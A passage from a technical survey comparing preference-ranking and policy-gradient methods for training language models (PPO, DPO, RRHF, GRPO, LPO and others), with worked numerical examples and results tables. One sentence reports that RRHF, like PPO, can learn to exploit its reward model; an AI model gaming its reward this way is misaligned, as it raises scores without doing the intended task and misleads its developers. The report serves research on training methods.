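| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

B is the second-best answer, but PPO pushes it down hardest because its probability has already risen about 150-fold since training began. D is the worst answer, but PPO pushes it down less because its probability has already fallen enough.

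The KL penalty equals DPO's model score. By DPO's derivation, the reward minus this penalty is the same for all answers once the policy is optimal, so PPO has a natural stopping point. A's model score should end up 0.3 above B's, the same as the gap between their preference scores. RRHF stops as soon as A's model score reaches B's, while DPO keeps widening the gap if the data always prefer A.

The value model also lets PPO credit tokens within an answer differently. If its prediction for A rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.65 halfway through, the advantage falls from 0.2 to 0.05, so the later tokens get a smaller push. RRHF pushes the log probability of every token in A equally.

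### One ranking step

For the same prompt, RRHF computes the probabilities of all four answers. B scores higher than A, so RRHF moves the two scores closer together. It doesn't generate text in this step, and it needs no value model because it compares the answers in the pool with each other.

Online DPO lies between the two methods. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss compares the best with the worst.

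| | PPO | Online DPO | DPO | RRHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models in memory | Policy, reference, reward, value | Policy, reference, reward | Policy, reference | Policy |
| When the model samples answers | During training | During training | Before training, if at all | Before training, if at all |
| What the loss uses | Size of the reward | Order | Order | Order |

RRHF's memory advantage is smaller than it appears in the table because, as Yuan and colleagues note, processing several answers at once takes more memory per prompt than PPO does.

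RRHF uses only the order of the preference scores, which protects it from a badly scaled reward model. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave its loss unchanged, while in PPO the rewards would outweigh the KL penalty unless the developer also raised β. But RRHF would still learn from a wrong order. If the reward model overrated D at 0.95, D would rank first, and RRHF would fine-tune the policy on D and train it to score D above the other three answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that RRHF, like PPO, can learn to exploit its reward model, as it did when they sampled answers during training.

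A method that ranks answers with a reward model has information that ordinary DPO lacks. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes such a method, argues that the fair comparison is with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and amount of sampling.

### Learning the reward from whole rankings

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan analyze what InstructGPT's team lost by splitting rankings into pairs to train the reward model. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, with the weights to be estimated, and that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model.

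Both approaches find the right weights given enough rankings, as long as the comparisons cover all the features. Fitting the whole ranking gives less variable estimates when there are many rankings. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, it had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine answers than with four. The advantage could be smaller in practice, because a real reward model changes its features as it trains and people's rankings may not follow Plackett-Luce.

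The theory also explains why a policy shouldn't simply pick the answer with the highest estimated reward. An answer that rarely appears in the comparisons can get a high estimate by luck. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan construct a case with four answers in which this policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. If the policy instead uses a cautious estimate, from the low end of the plausible range, the loss shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. They see PPO's KL penalty as a rough form of the same caution, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. RRHF's fine-tuning loss lacks this protection because its target is whichever answer in the pool scores highest.

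### RRHF against PPO

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, starting from three models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better:

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF, diverse beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the dataset | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

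PPO sampled its answers at random, so the closer comparison for Alpaca is with the randomly sampled version of RRHF, which reached −0.96 against PPO's −1.03.

Human judges saw no clear difference between PPO and the diverse beam search version of RRHF. RRHF won 27 comparisons, tied 48 and lost 25. Because only 52 comparisons had a winner, RRHF's true win rate, excluding ties, could be anywhere from about 38% to 66%.

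The test has other limits. The same reward model ranked RRHF's candidates, supplied the rewards for training PPO and scored both methods' answers, so the results show how well each method raised that model's scores. RRHF's candidate pools also included the dataset's two replies to each prompt, while PPO learned only from its own answers. Yuan and colleagues took PPO's settings from a run on a different model with 6 billion parameters, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage.

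### The case for PPO

Xu and colleagues got a very different result on the same dataset in 2024. They trained Llama 2 7B and graded it with a reward model that none of the methods had used in training. GPT-4 also compared each model's answers to 100 prompts with the replies people had preferred:

| Method | Reward | Wins, ties and losses against preferred replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.532 | – |
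| RRHF | 0.523 | 28, 33, 39 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37, 26, 37 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55, 21, 24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55, 18, 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57, 21, 22 |

RRHF and PRO did no better than fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues give training settings for DPO and PPO but not for these two, so the reason is unclear. If the pools contained only the dataset's two replies, a poor result for RRHF would be unsurprising, because Yuan and colleagues had found that training on those replies alone made Alpaca worse.

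Iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on the model's own newly scored answers, closed about 60% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. Human judges preferred PPO to DPO by 45 to 29 and to iterative DPO by 38 to 33, with the remaining comparisons tied.

PPO's lead was much larger on programming, where the reward came from tests. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten. It solved 15.2% of the problems after fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO, but only 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO.

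PPO needed careful tuning to do this well. On the easiest APPS problems, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6% within five attempts, and a basic version of PPO cut that to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so leaving them out wouldn't by itself explain PPO's modest results in the RRHF experiments.

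Xu and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to answers missing from the data. Their example resembles Im and colleagues' case of three answers, but here the third answer is missing from the data and has a probability of zero under the reference model. DPO's loss can still be at its minimum when the policy gives that answer a probability of 0.9. PPO can't arrive at such a policy, because its KL penalty covers everything the policy writes and would be infinite for the third answer.

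Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller advantage for PPO. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with each method on each of five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across six kinds of ability. It was better at coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe.

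The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on which of 14 datasets was used. A better reward model helped less than expected. Increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score by 4.2 points with best-of-n sampling but by only 0.6 after PPO, with most of the benefit in mathematics.

### Fresh answers or a different loss?

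The Xu and Ivison comparisons can't show whether PPO won because of its loss or because it trained on newly generated answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated these effects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only how often they updated the copy that generated the answers to the latest weights. In the offline version, the starting model generated all the answers. In every version, an automatic checker scored the mathematics answers and a reward model scored the chat answers. They also ran GRPO.

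| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| DPO, offline | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| DPO, update every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

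Fresh answers made a large difference on all three tests. The choice of loss mattered less. DPO with fresh answers and GRPO performed equally well on mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the chat tests. On mathematics, an update every 100 steps was enough, which lets the developer generate all the answers for those steps in parallel. On chat, updating so rarely made training unstable.

In another mathematics run, Lanchantin and colleagues applied the DPO loss to every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer in the pool. The results were about the same as with one random pair, and adding the GRPO loss made no substantial difference. However, the answers were marked only right or wrong, so there was no finer ranking to learn.

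Training on fresh answers has drawbacks. The reward model favoured long answers, and the chat models' answers grew longer during training. On mathematics, the models' choice of next token became much less varied. A model also can't learn from answers it never writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a general limit of online preference training. In the mixed training runs, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch because the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. A fixed pool of answers can include a correct solution from another source.

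*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) supports the view that the loss matters least. It compared eight algorithms and 20 variants of DPO in about 240 runs. Changing the DPO loss moved results by about 1 percentage point, the type of training by about 10, and the model's size by about 50. The ranking of the algorithms also changed with model size and task. All the models were from the Qwen 2.5 family, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the preferences were synthetic.

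### Why fresh answers help

It is puzzling that fresh answers help when a reward model labels them, because the labels contain no new information about what people want if that model learned from the same human comparisons as DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that offline and online training have the same best policy under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

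In practice, online training outperformed offline training when Pythia models were trained with the DPO loss to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version trained directly on human comparisons. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the best and worst. Online training scored 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. A second pass of offline training didn't close the gap, and nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely improved the result.

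Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that score well under that rule. DPO has to use the comparisons directly to learn how to write. In line with this, a separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's log ratio did, and a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of n summaries.

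They also tested cases where writing should be no harder than judging. With two-word summaries, online training added only about 1 point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which a judge would have to know the human-written summary to compute. These results fit the explanation well, but they all come from summarisation.

Fresh answers may also matter less if the first batch is well chosen. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that developers can work out before training how to sample a first batch that gives all later rounds nearly the best possible coverage of good answers.

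### Combining the methods

Developers can combine a preference loss with reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, applies DPO first and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained with GRPO on checkable problems and was also trained on tasks without checkable answers.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the order of training with online DPO, using a checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat:

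| Training | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4% | 27.8% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 34.9% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1% |

Training on chat last erased the model's gain in mathematics and left it below its starting level. Training on mathematics last kept most of that gain and gave the best chat score, possibly because Arena-Hard includes mathematics and programming questions.

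## How group-based policy gradients change the same ranking

PPO scores each answer against a value model's prediction. Group-based methods drop the value model, sample several answers to the same prompt and score each answer against the others. They therefore train on a candidate pool, as preference ranking does, and every update changes how the model ranks that pool. Qu and colleagues work out which ranking these methods push the model toward. Their method, Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO), trains on that ranking directly.

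### RLOO and GRPO

The plain policy gradient, an algorithm called REINFORCE, samples an answer, scores it and raises its log probability in proportion to the score. With a baseline b, the update is

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where ∇ log π is the direction in the model's weights that raises the answer's log probability fastest. Without the baseline, positive rewards would push up every sampled answer, including D. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities must add up to 1 and an equal push on every possible answer cancels out. But it makes the update less noisy.

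RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group:

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} r_j$$

This difference is the answer's advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer. With the preference scores of the running example as rewards, the advantages of A, B, C and D are 0.50, 0.10, −0.03 and −0.57. Subtracting the average of all four rewards instead gives 0.375, 0.075, −0.025 and −0.425. Before rounding, these are exactly three-quarters of the first values, so the choice of baseline affects only the size of the step.

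Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that language models don't need most of PPO's components. PPO was built for models that start from random weights, which a noisy update can badly damage. A pre-trained language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates vary less. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it made no meaningful difference. On dialogue and summaries, the plain policy gradient's win rate was 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. RLOO also beat PPO, DPO and RAFT, a method that fine-tunes on only the best sample. However, Xu and colleagues found in the same year that PPO's results depend heavily on tuning.

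GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In the example, μ is 0.525 and σ is 0.286, which gives advantages of 1.31, 0.26, −0.09 and −1.49. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. It includes the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, whereas RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward. Many projects that train reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2%.

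Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with two answers, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore produce the same update as rewards of 0.99 and 0.01. GRPO on pairs uses only the order of the answers and ignores the size of the gap between their rewards, a weakness that Liu and colleagues criticised in earlier ranking losses.

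### A step towards a target

LPO's model score, as described earlier, is the log ratio to the model that wrote the group. A softmax turns the scores into shares of the group:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

At the moment of sampling, every score is zero and every share is 1/K. Qu and colleagues prove that the policy gradient is then identical to a step that reduces the KL divergence of P from a target distribution w, the softmax of the advantages. A sketch of the proof:

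1. Let d_k = s_k − A_k be the gap between an answer's score and its advantage, and let d̄ be the average gap, weighted by the shares P.
2. Differentiating the divergence with respect to s_k gives P_k(d_k − d̄).
3. At the moment of sampling, P_k = 1/K and s_k = 0, so d_k = −A_k. The advantages average zero, so d̄ = 0.
4. The derivative is therefore −A_k/K. A step that lowers the divergence pushes each answer's log probability by A_k/K, which is exactly what the policy gradient does.

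Subtracting a baseline doesn't affect a softmax, so the target can also be written with the rewards themselves:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is the number the method divides its rewards by, and a lower τ gives a sharper target. The table adds the variants Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division, and MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward. The last column is for a group of eight solutions, one of which is correct.

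| Method | Temperature | Target for A, B, C, D | Target for the one correct solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 0.35, 0.26, 0.23, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| RLOO | (K − 1)/K | 0.38, 0.26, 0.23, 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MaxRL | mean reward | 0.44, 0.25, 0.21, 0.10 | 0.998 |
| GRPO | standard deviation | 0.60, 0.21, 0.15, 0.04 | 0.75 |

All four methods rank the answers in the same order but differ in how far apart they would put them. MaxRL's target separates the answers most on prompts the model nearly always fails, while GRPO's separates them most when almost all the solutions are wrong or almost all are right.

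The proof covers only the first step, and the softmax isn't the only target that fits it. If the divergence is measured in the other direction, of the target from P, the policy gradient is also an exact step towards a target of (1 + A_k)/K, provided no advantage is below −1. For the running example with τ = 1, that target is 0.344, 0.269, 0.244 and 0.144, close to the softmax's 0.350, 0.259, 0.234 and 0.157. The two would differ more if the rewards were more spread out.

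### Matching the target explicitly

LPO computes the softmax target and fits the shares to it. One version minimises the divergence used in the proof, which Qu and colleagues call the reverse KL. The other minimises the forward KL, the divergence of the target from the shares, and pushes each answer by

$$w_k - P_k$$

These pushes are never larger than 1, add up to zero across the group and vanish when the shares match the target. Here are the first steps for the running example, with positive numbers for an upward push:

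| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, τ = 1 | 0.094 | 0.019 | −0.006 | −0.106 |
| Forward KL, τ = 1 | 0.100 | 0.009 | −0.016 | −0.093 |
| Policy gradient, GRPO's τ | 0.328 | 0.066 | −0.022 | −0.371 |
| Forward KL, GRPO's τ | 0.353 | −0.039 | −0.101 | −0.213 |

At τ = 1, the policy gradient and the forward KL have nearly the same effect. With GRPO's sharper target, the policy gradient pushes B up because its reward is above average, but the forward KL pushes it down because its target of 0.21 is below its starting share of 0.25.

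The methods separate further once the model has moved. Suppose that several updates on this group have brought the model scores to 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. At τ = 1, the next step would be:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current share | 0.275 | 0.371 | 0.204 | 0.151 |
| Target | 0.350 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.157 |
| Policy gradient without clipping | 0.115 | 0.031 | −0.006 | −0.071 |
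| Forward KL | 0.075 | −0.112 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Reverse KL | 0.075 | −0.121 | 0.035 | 0.011 |

B has overshot its target, so both versions of LPO push it down. The policy gradient still pushes B up, harder than it did at the start, because B's advantage hasn't changed and its probability has risen. Clipping could stop that push but wouldn't reverse it.

PPO also pushed B down in the previous section, but its KL penalty counts the whole rise in B's probability since training began, while LPO counts only the rise since the model generated the group of answers.

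### A target instead of an order

The forward-KL pushes in the last table are the same as InfoNCA's at α = 1, since both losses fit a softmax of model scores to a softmax of rewards. InfoNCA measures its scores against a fixed reference model and can use answers from any source. For two answers, one right and one wrong, LPO is DPO with softer labels. At τ = 1, LPO's target shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and its pushes stop once the model reaches them, while DPO's targets are 1 and 0.

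On the same pool, the Plackett-Luce loss, which uses only the order of the answers, pushed B up slightly and D down strongly. LPO pushes D up slightly. If D were useless rather than just the worst of four, its target of 0.157 would be too high, so the temperature has to suit the rewards.

Group-based methods usually get their rewards from checkers that mark an answer right or wrong. A softmax gives answers with equal rewards the same target. If training raises one of them faster than the others, explicit matching evens them out. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the first gradient step is zero.

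Fresh sampling also changes what training has to correct. A stored pool can contain a bad answer that the model strongly prefers, and preference ranking trains the model to reverse that order. In a fresh group, the scores all start at zero, so there is no wrong order to reverse. The model's old preferences still affect training because they determine which answers are sampled for the group.

### Results for LPO

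Qu and colleagues tested LPO on mathematics with two sizes of Qwen3, on programming, on geometry problems with diagrams, and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In each of these five settings, they compared each version of LPO with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, for 15 comparisons per version. LPO used the other method's temperature in each comparison. Every method sampled eight answers per prompt and had no reference penalty.

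Both versions of LPO had the better training curve in 13 of the 15 comparisons on Pass@1, the average accuracy of a single answer. On Pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts, the forward-KL version won all 15 and the reverse-KL version 11. The final mathematics results are less one-sided. Each cell gives Pass@1 followed by Pass@k, in per cent:

| Model and temperature | Policy gradient | LPO, forward KL | LPO, reverse KL |
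| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 32.5 / 42.1 | 35.3 / 46.1 | 35.0 / 42.3 |
| 1.7B, Dr. GRPO | 32.2 / 42.2 | 33.4 / 42.5 | 32.9 / 43.9 |
| 1.7B, MaxRL | 32.4 / 42.8 | 35.0 / 45.6 | 33.6 / 45.0 |
| 8B, GRPO | 47.6 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 58.3 | 48.7 / 56.5 |
| 8B, Dr. GRPO | 49.1 / 60.4 | 49.5 / 59.4 | 47.7 / 56.9 |
| 8B, MaxRL | 48.6 / 58.2 | 50.5 / 63.1 | 50.6 / 60.3 |

The forward-KL version improves Pass@1 in every row, by about 2 points on average. Its Pass@k is lower in only one comparison, by one point, against Dr. GRPO on the larger model. Pass@k is averaged over four benchmarks, two of which have only 30 problems each, so one problem on either of those changes the average by about a point.

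In a separate Countdown test with one update per batch, the reverse-KL version's curves were nearly identical to GRPO's, as the proof predicts. The main experiments used only two updates per batch, so the model had changed very little when the second one began. A gain of 2.5 points on the 1.7B model is surprising for so small a difference, and some of it may be variation between runs.

The forward-KL version differs from the policy gradient from the first step. Qu and colleagues attribute its Pass@k results to the forward KL's tendency to cover everything in the target. This loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that the target includes, so the model keeps several ways of solving a problem. LPO models did produce more varied answers than the policy-gradient models.

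Another possible reason is how the method divides its effort among prompts. When answers are only right or wrong, the first step pushes all the correct answers in a group equally, so the two methods differ only in how hard they push. With GRPO's temperature and eight answers, the total upward push on the correct ones is:

| Correct answers in the group | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
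| LPO, forward KL | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The forward KL puts more of the update into problems that the model rarely solves, which are also where Pass@k can rise the most.

### Fitting each answer separately

Qu and colleagues also tried fitting the same target without the softmax over the group. The loss is then ordinary fine-tuning with weights:

$$L = -\sum_k w_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x)$$

On mathematics with the 1.7B model, this version did far worse than both LPO and GRPO. It pushes every answer up, including D with a force of 0.157, and the pushes add up to 1 instead of 0. The part of the push that all answers share would cancel out, as a baseline does, if averaged over infinitely many samples from the current model. With eight samples, this shared part is mostly noise, and the push doesn't fade as the model approaches the target.

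But weighted fine-tuning can work. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) sample all the answers from the reference model in advance, weight each in proportion to e^(r/β), and fine-tune on the stored set for several passes. They show that with unlimited samples, this method fits the same optimal policy that appears in DPO's derivation. Weighting by the raw reward does not fit that policy. If a right and a wrong answer each start with probability 0.5, raw rewards of 1 and 0 would move all the probability to the right one, however strong the KL penalty was meant to be.

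Their method, BOLT, slightly outscored GRPO with Qwen3 8B and cut optimisation time:

| Training | GSM8K | Hours | MATH | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.7% | – | 55.8% | – |
| Raw reward weights | 89.2% | 7.0 | 58.4% | 14.3 |
| GRPO | 90.0% | 45.4 | 61.4% | 55.7 |
| BOLT | 90.7% | 6.8 | 62.0% | 13.8 |

Each result comes from one run, so the leads of 0.7 and 0.6 points over GRPO may not be real, but the time saved is large. The results are consistent with the failure in Qu and colleagues' test, which used a smaller model and fresh samples. BOLT trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset, where fitting a fixed set of weights makes more sense.

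If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, BOLT needs on the order of 1,000 stored samples to have a correct solution to learn from. Training longer on the same samples won't add one. Shu and colleagues therefore also describe a version that samples again from the improved model after each round.

### Other ways to set the target

LPO begins with equal shares, whatever the model thought of the answers. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, begins instead with the model's own probabilities for the sampled answers, rescaled to add up to 1. The target multiplies each by the exponential of its standardised reward u, which is GRPO's advantage:

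$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{old}\, e^{u_k}}{\sum_j p_j^{old}\, e^{u_j}}$$

The method, TPO, pushes each answer by q_k − p_k, so it too stops at the target. The starting distribution matters a lot for long answers because TPO sums log probabilities over all tokens. If a model with the running example's policy log probabilities (−38, −60, −51 and −34) had just written the four answers, D would start with 98% of the group's probability and A with nearly all the rest. The target is 77% for D and 23% for A. TPO would push A up and D down by 0.21 each and barely push B and C, whereas GRPO, and LPO with GRPO's temperature, would push them noticeably.

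Kaddour's clearest results come from small transformers trained to reverse a sequence and rewarded only if every token was right. With sequences of ten tokens and eight attempts per prompt, TPO's error was 7.4% and GRPO's was 50.4%. Replacing TPO's target-matching with an ordinary policy gradient on the same standardised rewards raised the error above 99%, and so did removing p^old from the target. The result without p^old isn't evidence against LPO's equal starting shares, because LPO measures both the target and the model relative to the moment of sampling, while TPO without p^old would push equally rewarded answers towards the same absolute probability.

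On language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, TPO and GRPO scored about the same on GSM8K, at 85% to 87%. On a graph-colouring task, Qwen3 1.7B reached a training score of about 0.96 with TPO but stayed near zero with GRPO. Another model learned the task with both methods, reaching about 0.96 with TPO and 0.81 with GRPO. Kaddour notes that standardising rewards has a drawback, which GRPO shares. If one answer scores 0.001 and the rest score 0, the target becomes very sharp even though the difference is trivial.

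Explicit targets may be most useful when the samples are out of date, since the policy gradient matches them only at the moment of sampling. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, subtract a KL charge from each reward, as PPO does, and train until the charged rewards in a group are equal. Let q_k be answer k's share in a softmax of the charged rewards divided by β. The push is then

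$$q_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

In the running example, with β = 1 and the model that generated the group as the reference, the charged rewards are 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The pushes are 0.06, −0.08, 0.03 and 0.00, so this method also lowers B. The update doesn't use the probability ratio between the current model and the one that generated the samples, which can vary wildly for long answers.

When Zhang and Zhang updated the model 128 times before generating new samples, their method, GGPO, stayed as accurate as it was with 8 updates, while GRPO's accuracy declined. GGPO depends on regularly replacing its reference model with the current model. With a fixed reference, its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 46.6% to 33.0%.

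### Where GRPO settles with a reference penalty

LPO's experiments leave out the reference penalty, and the equivalence result concerns a single step. Vojnovic and Yun ask where GRPO comes to rest when the penalty is on. Ignoring clipping, they find

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}{1 - (a(y) - \bar{a})/\beta}$$

Here a(y) is the average advantage of answer y in groups drawn from the policy, and ā is the average of a(y) under the policy. In GRPO's optimum, this fraction replaces the exponential of the reward that appears in RLHF's.

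The reason is how GRPO estimates the KL divergence. The estimate is correct on average when the answers are sampled, but its gradient matches that of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. The swapped divergence heavily penalises the policy for giving up answers that the reference model would write.

If a question has two possible answers and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.1, GRPO with groups of two and β = 0.04 settles at 0.964 for the better answer and 0.036 for the worse one. That β was the default at the time in TRL, a widely used training library. If the penalty were the usual KL divergence instead of GRPO's, the worse answer would have a probability of about one in eight billion.

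In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation also reduces the penalty's relative weight as the policy concentrates on one answer. The rewards in a group then vary less, so the division magnifies the remaining differences. If developers drop the division and correct the penalty's gradient, GRPO's optimum takes essentially the same exponential form as RLHF's.

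## How many candidates to rank for each prompt

Sampling more answers to a prompt makes the best of them better, but each doubling of the pool adds less than the one before. Suppose preference scores follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The higher of two scores is their average plus half the distance between them. The average is zero in expectation and the expected distance is 2/√π, so the better of two answers lies on average 1/√π, or 0.56, standard deviations above the mean. For n answers, the expected best is

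$$m_n = \int x \; n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the share of answers that score below x. The worst answer lies, on average, the same distance below the mean.

| Answers | Expected best | Gain from the last doubling | Pairs | Average gap between neighbours in the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 6 | 0.69 |
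| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 28 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 120 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 496 | 0.13 |

Going from 2 answers to 8 takes six more samples and improves the best answer by 0.86 standard deviations, while going from 8 to 32 takes 24 more samples and improves it by another 0.65. The same arithmetic applies to group size in reinforcement learning.

### Answers sampled, answers kept and comparisons made

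Studies of pool size can vary how many answers a developer samples, how many of those go into training, or how many pairs the loss compares. For example, a developer might sample 200 answers, keep two and compare that one pair, or sample eight, keep them all and compare all 28 pairs.

The compute needed for sampling grows in proportion to the number of answers per prompt. For 60,000 prompts, about the size of UltraFeedback, sampling five answers per prompt produces 300,000 answers, and sampling 200 produces 12 million. The compute needed for scoring grows at the same rate if a reward model rates each answer separately, but in proportion to the number of pairs if a judge compares answers two at a time, as in LiPO.

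Training time depends on how many answers the developer keeps for each prompt, because the model has to process each one in full. Comparing the answers adds almost no time, since each comparison only subtracts one score from another. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in about 3.5 hours with two answers per prompt and in 11.7 to 12.9 hours with eight. With eight answers, training took 12.7 hours when they compared the best answer with each of the others and 12.6 hours when they compared all 28 pairs.

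Memory can also limit the number of answers kept. With most ranking losses, how much to adjust the model for any one answer depends on the scores of the whole pool, and holding the intermediate results for every answer at once takes a lot of memory. A trainer can avoid this by computing all the scores first and then processing the answers again one by one, though this requires some extra computation.

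### Keeping more answers

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues on a small Qwen2 model comes closest to isolating the effect of keeping more answers. Each prompt had a pool of eight, and they always kept the answers with the highest and lowest scores. They then added answers at random from the middle, so a longer list never had a better best answer. One of the losses, Ordinal Preference Optimization (OPO), is the earlier version of PPA. The table averages the win rates from two reward models against the starting model, with β = 0.1:

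| Loss | 2 answers | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.8% | 62.1% | 61.3% | 62.2% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 61.3% | 62.6% | 62.4% | 61.5% |
| Plackett-Luce | 58.6% | 62.4% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| LiPO-λ | 59.2% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.7% |
| ApproxNDCG | 58.7% | 58.1% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| OPO | 60.0% | 61.4% | 62.1% | 62.8% |

With nearly 2,000 test prompts, differences of about a point could be chance. DPO and Plackett-Luce gained 3 to 4 points from the first two middle answers but showed no clear gain from the next four. OPO and LiPO-λ improved at every step, though LiPO-λ was still behind DPO with eight answers.

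These patterns also depend on β. At β = 0.05, OPO did slightly worse with six answers than with four, and ApproxNDCG fell from 59.9% with two answers to 56.5% with eight. A developer who tested only that setting would conclude that ApproxNDCG works best with two answers.

The number of different answers compared with the best one seems to matter more than the total number of comparisons. In the Mistral 7B results given earlier, DPO gained about 12 points when it compared the best answer with each of the other seven instead of only the worst. Comparing all 28 pairs brought no further gain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a single rejected answer may be too obviously bad to teach the model much, and that using several reduces this risk.

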